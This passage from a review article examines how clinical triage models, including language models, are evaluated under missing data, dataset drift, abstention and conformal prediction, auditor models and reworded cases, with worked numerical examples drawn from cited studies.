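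The further-trained Qwen model lost at most four percentage points of agreement, which the researchers take as a sign that training on local records helps a model cope with incomplete notes. The result is encouraging, but physicians who reviewed the first 100 cases agreed with the nurse's level in only 74, so a four-point change is small compared with the uncertainty in the reference labels.

The sample was also unusually clean, because the researchers chose the 353 visits from about 10,000 that had the core documentation the study needed. They left out children who went straight to a treatment room and those who came mainly for mental health problems. They describe the results as a probable upper bound on performance with routine notes.

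Summarising a note can also remove facts. A paediatric emergency physician compared 50 of the vignettes with their source notes and found discrepancies in 10%, mostly omissions. With the original Qwen model, using vignettes instead of raw notes reduced disagreement from 59.4% to 51.7% but raised under-triage from 6.0% to 20.7%. The study doesn't show how much of that increase came from the omissions, but a hospital that adds a summarising step should check under-triage separately from overall disagreement.

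### Why random deletion is a mild test

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) removed much more information in *TRIAGE*, but from intensive-care records. In their system, also called TRIAGE, a language model sets out the evidence for each possible outcome before it estimates the risk. They tested it on five datasets of roughly 12,000 to 39,000 patient stays each. Four of the five prediction tasks were for death in hospital, and the fifth was for sepsis within six hours.

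The researchers removed between 10% and 50% of the variables at random, so a patient's record might lose every potassium reading. They measured the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare. TRIAGE lost an average of 6.6 points across both measures and all five datasets as the share removed rose from 10% to 50%. Two conventional models, GRU-D and STraTS, lost 6.9 points each, and KEDGN, the least robust of the five systems, lost 10.5. These figures exclude any loss from removing the first 10% of the variables.

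The seven-point loss may understate the effect of missing data, because another experiment in the same paper shows that the effect depends heavily on which values are missing. For 1,000 patients, the researchers deleted measurements that TRIAGE had cited as evidence for its prediction and, for comparison, the same number at random. Random deletion hardly changed the model's predictions, but they changed increasingly as more of the cited measurements were deleted. When all the cited measurements were gone, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance.

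The patients in that dataset had an average of 401 measurements each, so when one reading is missing at random, others usually contain similar information. A triage nurse may have only five or six vital signs and a sentence about the main complaint. If the note omits that the pain began suddenly, there may be nothing else in it to show this.

Real gaps also affect some patients more than others. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' physical status scale (severe, life-threatening disease) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore gets a sicker sample, and a model trained on all patients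 may learn that a sparse record means good health.

A patient may also have a sparse record because they are usually treated elsewhere. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, point out that one institution's records may miss critical events because patients also go to others. In their admission model, Williams and colleagues entered three years if the date of the last admission was blank, so a patient who had left another hospital the week before could appear to have had no recent admission.

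Random deletion doesn't reproduce these patterns. When a nurse skips the blood pressure reading because a patient looks well, the patient usually is well. But a few of these patients are seriously ill, and the reading might have been the only sign.

In one of the datasets in the TRIAGE paper, Jang and colleagues found 65 intensive-care stays with no usable measurements in any of the 34 variables recorded over time. All 65 had a sepsis label, though only about three would be expected to at the dataset's overall rate of about 4%. The researchers removed these stays. A model trained with them could have learned that an empty record means sepsis, a rule that would fail at a triage desk, where every new patient's record starts out empty.

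### Six years of drift in one emergency department

Deletion experiments keep the patients and the hospital fixed. Williams and colleagues studied what happens as both change, using 589,310 visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. They trained their admission model on visits from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023 as if the hospital had been using it. They left one version unchanged, retrained a second every six months and retrained a third every three months, each time adding the new visits to all the old ones.

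They first measured how far the inputs had moved with the population stability index. This divides the values of an input into bins and compares the share of patients in each bin before and after:

index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

An index above 0.1 counts as moderate drift and one above 0.25 as substantial. For example, if the share of patients with one complaint rose from 10% to 25%, and all other complaints were grouped into a second bin, the index would be 0.16.

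The age distribution hardly changed, with an index below 0.02, though the average patient was 1.7 years older in the last year than in the first. The index for presenting complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter. The time since the last emergency visit drifted moderately in 2018 and 2019 and substantially in most quarters after 2020. The researchers trained a separate model to tell the early visits from the later ones. Its AUROC was 0.701, so the two groups were clearly different.

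They then checked whether the predictions were still accurate. Besides using the usual measures, they added up the predicted probabilities for each day's patients to forecast how many beds the hospital would need.

| Measure | 2016–17 | 2018–23, never retrained | 2018–23, retrained every six months | 2018–23, retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
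| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Sensitivity | 57.2% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The AUROC of the unchanged model rose slightly while its bed forecasts became much worse. This can happen because the AUROC measures only ranking. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day in those six years and admitted about 62. If a model overestimated everyone's risk by four percentage points, it would still rank them in the same order, but its forecast would be about eight beds too high. The same error would matter in a triage service with a fixed referral threshold, because it would put some patients above it.

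The starting error of 0.04 beds is smaller than chance alone would usually produce on a single day, so overestimates and underestimates apparently cancel out in this measure. The later figure therefore suggests a lasting tendency to predict too many or too few admissions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, roughly quadrupled, which supports this interpretation.

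Retraining reduced the problem, but even the retrained models' bed errors grew over the six years, possibly because old visits still dominated the training data. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. The unchanged model did worst in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

### Who arrives and what the inputs mean

A change in the mix of patients does not necessarily make a model's probabilities wrong, but a change in the admission rate for a given complaint does. In the Perth records, 41% of patients with chest pain were admitted and 7% of those with limb injuries. A model that had learned these rates would predict 24 admissions from 50 patients of each kind. If the mix shifted to 70 with chest pain and 30 with limb injuries, it would predict 31, which would still be right because the rate for each complaint had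 not changed. If instead the mix stayed the same but a new clinic allowed the hospital to send home half of the chest pain patients it would have admitted, the true number would fall to 14 while the model still predicted 24.

A change in who arrives is usually called covariate drift, and a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome is usually called concept drift. Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the model's performance, so their results don't separate the two. They conclude that covariate drift worsened calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, but their design can't rule out changes in the hospital's admission practice as the cause.

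The largest shifts the researchers found are ambiguous in the same way. More patients may have arrived with certain complaints, or nurses may have begun to choose different entries for the same complaints. The researchers attribute the shift in time since the last visit to patients returning more often. But if the hospital's records did not go far back in 2016, a similar shift could have occurred because the records grew longer and left fewer blanks.

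The admission rate also fell from 31.8% in 2018 to 28.1% in 2022, then rose to 32.5% in 2023. A change that quick may reflect bed space or admission policy as well as the patients. Researchers could separate the causes by reweighting the 2016–17 visits to resemble the later arrivals and measuring how much of the forecasting error this reproduces. Any remaining error would suggest that the meaning of the inputs had changed.

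### When the recording fails

A recording of the triage conversation could preserve details that a nurse doesn't type, but recording can also fail. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) used recorded interviews from a hospital in Lille, France, where 73,236 patients visited the emergency department over seven months in 2024. Fewer than ten nurses volunteered to record, and they recorded interviews with 681 patients. After exclusions, 657 remained, or 0.9% of all visits.

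The 24 excluded patients were 3.5% of those recorded. The paper explains the exclusions inconsistently, attributing six to missing data and 18 to poor transcripts in one place, and citing lost equipment and technical failures in another. Audio quality varied substantially among the remaining recordings, which led to transcription errors. Trained staff had typed the transcripts by hand and two reviewers had checked them, so software that transcribes speech live in a noisy department might well do worse.

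Unrecorded conversations are a bigger problem. The researchers think the sample probably missed chaotic shifts, patients who needed treatment before anyone could interview them, and people who were confused or had difficulty with the language. Only four of the 657 in the sample were in the most urgent category.

The paper's best model, which combined a French language model with XGBoost, reportedly matched the consensus of three senior physicians for 90.0% of patients. This figure seems to include patients the model was trained on, although the paper reports it as a validation result. The learning curves show perfect accuracy on the 526 training patients and about 50% on the 131 validation patients, which averages to 90% over all 657. The reported sensitivity for the two most urgent levels is also based on 90 patients, which is every patient at those levels in the dataset.

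The researchers also did not test the model on poor-quality audio. They state that its behaviour with poor recordings, incomplete vital signs or technical failures remains unknown. A useful test would add noise to clear recordings or cut out parts of the patient's answers, then measure how often the urgency level changed and in which direction.

### What people would have done

Records also can't show how people would have responded to a model's advice. If the further-trained Qwen model rated a child as level 2 and the nurse had recorded level 3, the record shows only what happened after the nurse's decision, not whether the nurse would have changed the level after seeing the model's answer or whether the child would then have received care sooner.

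The disagreement over the Epic model partly depends on this. Kamran and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients, whereas Epic's reply concerned what happened to patients in hospitals that used it. Both could be right, because a model that ranks patients poorly could still help if its alerts prompted nurses to check on patients they had overlooked. If staff had learned to dismiss alerts, even a much more accurate model could achieve nothing.

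## Safeguards tested on past records: abstaining, flagging and withholding advice

Developers can use old records to build and test safeguards against incomplete data, though these records can't show how people respond to advice. The simplest safeguard is to tell the model which values are missing.

### Marking what is missing

A missing-value indicator is an extra column that holds a 1 when a value is missing and a 0 when it is present. The software still fills the empty cell, for example with the median, but the model can learn a separate risk for patients whose value nobody recorded.

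Suppose a department sees 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are seriously ill, and nurses skip the blood pressure reading when a patient looks well. They skip it for 20 of the ill patients and 3,800 of the others. Among the patients they do measure, 180 ill patients and 5,130 others have a normal reading. A model that fills each gap with a normal value gives patients with a missing reading and patients with a normal one the same risk, 2.2%. If the model also has an indicator for missing readings, it estimates the risk at 0.5% when the reading is missing and 3.4% when it is normal. If the department gives priority to anyone above 2%, the indicator avoids 3,800 unnecessary priorities but misses 20 ill patients. A 2% threshold implies that missing one ill patient is as bad as 49 unnecessary priorities. The 20 misses are therefore equivalent to 980 unnecessary priorities, far fewer than the 3,800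 avoided, so the indicator is worth using here.

Then the department runs short of staff, and nurses skip the blood pressure reading for 40% of patients, regardless of how ill they look. The 4,000 unmeasured patients now include 200 (5%) who are seriously ill, but the model still estimates their risk at 0.5% and leaves them all to wait. The cruder model would have estimated their risk at 2.2% and given them priority.

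In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) used simulated data to test whether a model with two inputs, one of which could be missing, benefited from an indicator showing when that value was missing. In most of their scenarios, the indicator made little difference. It helped when the patient's eventual outcome affected whether the value was missing. The model then performed better than even one with complete data, because the missingness carried information about the outcome. But when the same model was run on complete records, it underestimated the average risk. Missing values were more common in the simulation among patients who had the outcome, so the model predicted lower risk when a record was complete. A hospital could cause the same error by making a field compulsory.

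These simulations kept the reasons for missing data the same in training and use, which favours indicators. The benefit of indicators on real records can be small. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested three methods on hospital records to predict bloodstream infections linked to central lines (catheters in large veins). All three performed similarly with or without indicators.

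Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked out when an indicator remains valid after recording habits change. If values go missing by chance, or for reasons that depend only on facts that staff always record, such as age, then this probability stays the same however common the gaps become:

P(outcome | recorded values, which values are missing)

The blood pressure example does not meet the condition because nurses decided whether to take a reading by how the patient looked, which is not in the record. A missing-value indicator can add most when a missing value reflects something unrecorded about the patient, but that is also when a change in recording habits can make the indicator misleading.

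Some missing data can't be flagged with an indicator. Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records showed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. A patient not marked as vaccinated could therefore be unvaccinated, or could have had the vaccine without the provider being told. If the provider added a question to its intake form, the recorded rate would suddenly rise without any change in the patients. The researchers prove that the best possible linear model before such a change can afterwards do worse than giving everyone the average prediction. The same problem arises when a free-text note doesn't mention a symptom.

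Developers can also discourage a model from relying on values that are often missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) does this with a penalty during training. But the resulting model can also lose accuracy when the pattern of gaps changes, and it may do worse than a model with missing-value indicators when the gaps are informative.

### Training with deliberate gaps

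Another approach is to delete inputs during training so that the model gets used to working without them. *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (2026) sets out a clear version for 21 clinical fields:

1. For each training patient, draw a random number *r* between 0 and 1.
2. Draw another random number for each field, and keep the field only if its number is below *r*.
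3. Blank the other fields, train on what remains, and draw new numbers the next time.

The model therefore receives records ranging from full to empty. The method blanks whole fields because deleting part of an answer would produce a record that no real patient could have.

*Knockout* (2024) tested a similar method on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. When the researchers removed one input at a time, the model trained with gaps had a higher AUROC than the usual baseline in the vast majority of cases. They used one code for values they had deleted and another for values already missing. This is sensible because the deletions were random, but a nurse may have had a reason to skip a reading.

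The gains can be small. In *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (2026), heavy dropping raised a ranking score for lung cancer survival from 0.658 to 0.673, each with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The same dropping made one of the two comparison models worse.

None of these three tests involved emergency triage. Random dropping prepares a model mainly for random gaps, and the intensive-care experiment by Jang and colleagues showed that models cope with these much better than with losing the measurements a prediction depends on. Neither indicators nor dropping lets a model abstain, so it still gives an answer when the record is almost empty.

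### How CRS-Triage decides when to abstain

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can abstain, leaving the decision to a person. The model makes one prediction from structured data, such as age, mode of arrival and vital signs, and another from the text of the main complaint. It then estimates how reliable each prediction is.

For the structured data, the reliability score is the weighted share of fields that contain a value:

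reliability = sum of the weights of the filled fields ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose oxygen saturation and blood pressure have a weight of 3 each, heart rate 2, and temperature and respiratory rate 1 each. A record without a temperature scores 0.9, and one without a blood pressure scores 0.7. The model learns the weights in training and applies them to every patient, so a missing oxygen reading lowers the score as much for a patient with a sprained ankle as for one with asthma. The score also doesn't reflect whether a value is correct, so a mistyped heart rate counts as fully reliable.

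The text score combines the length of the complaint with two measures of how certain the text-based prediction is. A long, clear note that leaves out the sudden onset of a headache could therefore score well.

Next, the model compares the two predictions and combines them. Each source supplies an amount of evidence for each of the five triage levels. The model multiplies that evidence by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the source's reliability and certainty and on how well the two predictions agree. After adding up the evidence, it calculates:

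probability of a level = (evidence for that level + 1) ÷ (total evidence + 5)

uncertainty = 5 ÷ (total evidence + 5)

If the total evidence is 20 and 16 of it supports level 3, the probability of level 3 is 68% and the uncertainty is 0.2. If poor reliability halves all the evidence, the probability falls to 60% and the uncertainty rises to 0.33. With no evidence, each level has a probability of 20% and the uncertainty is 1.

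The final confidence score is a weighted combination of seven quantities, rescaled to between 0 and 1. These are the two reliability scores, the certainty of the two separate predictions and of the combined one, the agreement between the two sources, and the gap between the two most probable levels. The model answers if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. Training penalises each level of under-triage three times as heavily as a level of over-triage. It also penalises average confidence below a target, since otherwise the model could avoid mistakes by abstaining on everyone.

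The researchers tested the model on held-out patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, which contains 418,100 visits to a Boston emergency department, and from an independent dataset, MC-MED.

| Patients | Under-triage, MIMIC-IV-ED | Under-triage, MC-MED |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, with no abstention | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| The 80% with the highest confidence | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| The other 20%, if the model had decided | 29% | 35% |

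The last row is calculated by subtraction. The model would under-triage 112 of 1,000 MC-MED patients if it triaged them all. If it triaged only the 800 it is most confident about, it would under-triage 42, so the other 70 are among the 200 it abstains on. The model would have under- or over-triaged 69% of those 200, compared with 17.1% of the 800 it triaged.

Much of this improvement doesn't depend on the reliability scores. The researchers also compared ways of choosing which fifth of patients to hand back, using an average penalty that counts under-triage more heavily. On the Boston data, the penalty fell from 0.406 without abstention to 0.315 when the model abstained whenever its top probability was low, 0.239 with a rule that also considered the cost of errors, and 0.208 with the full confidence score.

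A bigger problem is that the reference labels are the triage levels that staff recorded, so when the model hands a patient to a nurse, the nurse's answer is correct by definition. The test therefore shows that the model can identify patients on whom it would disagree with nurses, but not that nurses triage those patients well. In the study by Sax and colleagues, Californian nurses mistriaged about a third of visits, judged by later outcomes.

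Qiang and colleagues also damaged the test records. Deleting half of the structured values lowered the normalised reliability score to 0.684 in the Boston data, and deleting half of the text lowered the text's score to 0.713. The first drop was expected, because that score counts filled fields. A more demanding test replaced the main complaint with one from a patient at a different triage level, and the disagreement score detected these swaps with an AUROC of 0.823. The researchers don't report how many patients the model under-triaged on damaged records, which a hospital would most need to know.

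Raising the penalty ratio from 3 to 5 would prevent 160 cases of under-triage among 10,000 Boston patients but add 340 cases of over-triage. Developers must set this ratio during training, whereas users of a language model can state one in the prompt.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn any model's probabilities into a set of plausible triage levels. The method needs calibration patients whose correct level is known and who were not in the model's training data. Suppose the department has nine such patients and wants the set to include the correct level 80% of the time.

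1. For each calibration patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct level from 1. This is the patient's error score.
2. Sort the scores. Here they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Multiply one more than the number of patients by the target, 10 × 0.8 = 8, and take the eighth score, 0.70, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, keep every level whose error score would be at most 0.70, which means every level with a probability of at least 30%.

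If the model gives a new patient 8% for level 2, 80% for level 3 and 12% for level 4, the set contains only level 3 and the model can answer. If another patient gets 36%, 52% and 12%, the set contains levels 2 and 3, and the model passes the case to a nurse. A higher target leaves more cases undecided. With a target of 90%, the cut-off would be the ninth score, 0.90, so any level with at least a 10% probability would stay in the set, and even the first patient would have two possible levels.

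*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* states the guarantee, in which *α* is the error rate that the user accepts:

P(the correct level is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

This holds however bad the model is, as long as the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In the example, the new patient's error score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it falls in the first eight 80% of the time.

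The guarantee applies only to the average over all patients. Suppose a tenth of patients are truly level 2, and the set includes the correct level for 35% of them and 85% of everyone else. The average is 80%, so the guarantee holds even though the set misses the correct level for most of the sicker patients. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* makes the related point that good overall coverage doesn't limit the error rate among patients for whom staff act on the prediction.

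Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, measured how many cases go undecided when a model can abstain. They used records of 560,486 emergency visits to build and test a model that predicts patients' disposition at triage. The test covered a random sample of 56,000 visits.

| Setting | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| Conformal, 60% confidence | 4.9% | 74% | 95% |
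| Conformal, 90% confidence | 34.5% | 88% | 99% |

The lower setting brings little improvement. At the higher setting, the model leaves about 19,300 of the 56,000 test visits undecided, and the better sensitivity appears to apply only to the visits it does decide.

Dataset shift can break the guarantee because new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration patients. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* calibrated a model separately for each type of skin lesion, aiming for prediction sets that included the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. They did so for 90.4% of the original test images but only 84.2% of images from an outside source. The share of cases that the system kept, rather than sending them for review or deferring them, fell from 32.4% to 11.5%. Keeping fewer cases is reasonable when images are unfamiliar,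 but coverage was still below the target, and accuracy on the kept cases fell from 97.9% to 93.0%.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. The earlier headache model was trained on telephone callers, so it assigns every silent chat user a risk of 0.21%. A rule that abstains only when the model's confidence is low would not withhold any of those answers. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that common summary measures can hide failures of abstention in models that classify clinical conditions.

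The sepsis model COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to detect unfamiliar records (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). It compares each new record with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the record resembles neither group closely enough, perhaps because too many values are missing, the model returns "indeterminate". In emergency departments this happened in 13.6–16.1% of the time windows without sepsis and 6.5–9.9% of those with it. At a second hospital's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.172 for an ordinary neural network. In a department with 20 patients, that would be about one false alarm every 80 minutes instead of one every 17. The two models differed in other ways too, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

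### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

When a model abstains, someone else must decide. In hospitals where clinicians already make the decisions, software can hide the model's less trustworthy predictions from them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using an auditor model to estimate whether the first model's prediction is likely to be wrong or unusually uncertain.

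The records came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV-ED dataset. In the first task, the model predicted at triage whether a patient would die during the visit or need intensive care within 24 hours. In the second, it predicted at discharge whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days.

The researchers simulated how clinicians would respond to the model's advice, without involving any clinicians. They took the clinician's first decision from the record and then applied one of two rules. Under the first rule, the clinician always accepted advice about patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. Under the second, the clinician accepted advice only if it implied that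 the patient was sicker than the first decision suggested. A level 2 patient could move to level 1, a patient at level 3, 4 or 5 could move to level 2, and a patient about to go home could be admitted.

The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | All advice shown | Some advice hidden |
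|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding some of the model's advice lost most of the benefit at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, hiding advice prevented most or all of the harm, though clinicians in Boston still did best without the model. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the model or its clinicians perform better before it installs an auditor to decide which advice to hide. The auditors were also poor at recognising good advice. When the researchers substituted an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, showing all its advice at Vanderbilt's triage desk gave an AUROC of 0.941,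 while hiding some gave between 0.772 and 0.842.

The discharge results warrant some caution. About half of the patients in both datasets counted as returning within 30 days, and the clinicians' decisions predicted this with an AUROC above 0.9. That seems too high for a forecast of the next month and may partly reflect how the researchers coded the decisions and outcomes.

Brown and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups defined by race, age and gender. The score for each pair of groups is half the difference in sensitivity plus half the difference in false alarm rates, so 0 means the error rates are equal. If a model catches 80% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another, with false alarm rates of 20% and 16%, the score is 0.07. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, at least one form of hiding advice was as fair as the clinicians alone,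 or fairer. When the clinicians were more accurate, hiding advice either made the result less fair or made no significant difference. An auditor could learn to hide predictions mainly for one group, depriving that group of useful advice, but the researchers did not find this in their experiments.

Under the second rule, the simulated clinician never accepts reassuring advice, so the simulation also leaves out the serious danger that the model could persuade a clinician to under-triage a patient. It doesn't show how clinicians would respond when the advice they usually see is missing, either. Brown and colleagues suggest that people might ignore advice that appears only some of the time, or learn to trust whatever the auditor lets through, which would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

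### Sixty patients a day

In a department with 300 arrivals a day, a model that abstains on 20% of them would hand 60 patients back to the nurses. At the MC-MED error rates, the model would have been wrong about 41 of those 60, including 21 it would have under-triaged. It would also be wrong about 41 of the 240 it keeps, including 13 it would under-triage. The 60 patients it hands back are probably among the hardest for nurses to triage too, though the records don't prove it.

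The model therefore saves less than 80% of nurses' triage time. Suppose triage takes three minutes on average, or 900 minutes a day, but six minutes for each of the 60 difficult patients. Those patients alone take 360 minutes, so the model saves at most 60% of the time. The actual saving would be smaller because a nurse still has to take the vital signs that the model uses. Abstentions may also rise on the busiest nights, when staff leave more fields empty. If the model abstained on 34.5% of patients, the rate that Abdulai and colleagues found with their stricter setting, nurses would have to triage 104 patients a day themselves.

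Nurses can also be wrong about these patients. In *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, nurses at a community emergency department in Ontario correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 85.8% of the time, mostly because they correctly expected people to go home. They identified only 30–40% of the patients the hospital admitted. These figures measure predictions of admission rather than urgency, and they cover all patients, not only the difficult ones.

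The model might hand back fewer patients if it gave its reason for abstaining. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that staff may not know what to do with an indeterminate result. They suggest separating cases with many missing values from the rest and recommending an action for each group, such as further laboratory tests. At a triage desk, the action could be taking a blood pressure, and on an advice line it could be a structured interview. If 40 of the 60 patients lacked only a reading or two, a nurse could take the measurements and run the model again. This might leave as few as 20 patients to judge without the model. Old records can't test this, because they don't contain the readings the nurse would have taken. Shashikumar and colleagues also suggest using the weekly rate of indeterminate results to signal that the model needs updating.

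## Tests that alter written cases

A hospital record holds one version of a patient's story, in one nurse's words, so researchers rewrite the case and run the model again to test whether different wording leads to a different disposition.

### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher might give the model a plain description of a man with two hours of chest pressure, nausea and a cold sweat, then give it copies that each differ in one way. One copy has typing errors, another begins "it's probably nothing", and a third adds that he came to the emergency department nine times last year. He is in the same danger in every copy, so a sound model should recommend emergency care each time.

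Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, measure the effect of each change on the Emergency Severity Index, where level 1 is the most urgent:

shift = level after the change − level before the change

A positive shift is a move towards under-triage, and a negative shift is a move towards over-triage. The researchers count each direction separately because the two can cancel out in an average. If an added phrase leads the model to rate 50 of 1,000 cases one level less urgent and 50 others one level more urgent, the average shift is zero, even though the model has changed its answer for 100 cases.

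Researchers need a reference label to tell whether a shift made a model's answer worse, because the first answer may have been wrong. Stability also does not prove that a model performs well, since a model that rates every patient as level 3 never shifts.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text entered twice may produce two different dispositions. Aljohani and colleagues turned this randomness off. Researchers who leave it on should first run the unaltered cases twice to measure how often answers change by chance. If 6% change between those runs, much of a 10% change rate after adding typing errors may be due to chance.

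### Patients who leave things out

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain. They gave each patient one of 33 diagnoses, in roughly equal numbers, and symptoms that fitted the international criteria for it. A scripted doctor asked about all of about 40 clinical features or only some of them, down to 20% (eight questions). A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, wrote the patient's replies in an assigned manner, such as rambling, catastrophising or using limited English. The researchers then gave the transcripts to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

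| Result | Model | Complete history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it was inappropriate to decide on a scan or lumbar puncture | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Sent an emergency to routine follow-up or self-management | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |

The rise from 5.2% to 13.8% that Sivanathan and colleagues cite concerns decisions about tests. For triage, the models had to choose between the emergency department, a review within 48 hours, routine follow-up in one to six months, and self-management. They could not decline or ask another question, so the lower half of the table shows forced guesses.

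Given a complete history of a headache case, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 97.5% of the time. When it was given only 20% of the history, the list should have grown, but it still averaged about 5.3 entries. GPT-5.2 listed a bleed around the brain, meningitis and two other dangerous conditions in no more than half of the cases where each was the true diagnosis. Labmate Online's *LLMs fall short in differential diagnosis if in initial low-data clinical consultations* (2026) describes a similar weakness in 21 models, which could reach the right diagnosis from full data but struggled with the reasoning that leads there. That study did not measure how well the models judged urgency.

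Random omission is a much harsher test here than it was with the intensive-care records, because eight answers can't make up for the missing ones. But the models were given transcripts, which, unlike a patient's own message, show which questions the doctor asked. A reader can therefore see that nobody asked how quickly the symptoms began.

The increase in unsafe triage is large, but part of it may reflect a defensible guess that emergencies are rare. The percentages imply that about 43 of the roughly 200 transcripts at each level of completeness were emergencies, or more than a fifth. In the invented headache service, only 1% of patients had a bleed. A model that assumes emergencies are that rare, and gets almost no information from the transcript, may reasonably recommend routine care unless the cost ratio is high. The unsafe triage rate also counts only emergencies, so a model that sent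 every patient with a headache to hospital would get a perfect score. However, an urgent review within 48 hours also counted as safe and costs far less than an emergency visit, so sending 43% of emergencies to routine care or no care is hard to defend.

Auger and Scott did not have doctors triage the same transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how much more cautious doctors would have been, if at all.

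When the transcript held 40% of the history or less, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in 100% of bleeds where one is usually indicated. But there seem to have been only 16 such bleeds across all levels of completeness, and GPT-5.2 advised against the puncture in two of them (12.5%), so the 100% rests on two patients at most. A more informative result is that the models still gave a definite yes or no when the transcript omitted the time of onset, which determines whether a puncture is needed, though they could have said that it was inappropriate to decide.

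Among simulated patients with emergencies, GPT-5.2 also gave unsafe triage to 23.5% of women and 7.3% of men. Every patient was different, so some of this gap could come from chance differences between the women and men in diagnoses or missing answers. Rerunning each transcript with only the sex changed would show how much of the gap is due to sex.

### Untidy and uncertain writing

Hedging, unlike typing errors, may change the medical evidence in a case. In the headache service, patients who report sudden onset have an 8.3% risk of a bleed, and those who deny it have a 0.11% risk. If patients who write "I think it came on suddenly" are right half the time, their risk is about 4.2%. If missing a bleed is 15 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the referral threshold is 6.25%, so the service should refer the patient who is sure but not the one who hedges. If it is 300 times as bad, the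 service should refer both. A model may therefore be right to change its disposition when a patient hedges.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) separates the two effects better. It adds phrases suggesting that the information is ambiguous or incomplete, at several levels of uncertainty, without changing the clinical content or the correct answer. The added phrases could reasonably lower a model's confidence, but they are not grounds for a different answer.

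Another way to judge a change in a model's answer is to see whether clinicians change theirs too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians on cases in which the patient's gender, the style of the language or the format had been altered. When gender or style changed but the clinical content stayed the same, the models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. The researchers warn that reformatting a case may hide or play down some clinical information, so a change in the answer is then harder to interpret.

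In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) also altered clinical cases in realistic ways and checked whether the effects differed between men and women. According to MIT News, they concluded that language models take nonclinical information into account when making clinical decisions. Gourabathina points out that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, and that answering these is very different from judging how severe a case is.

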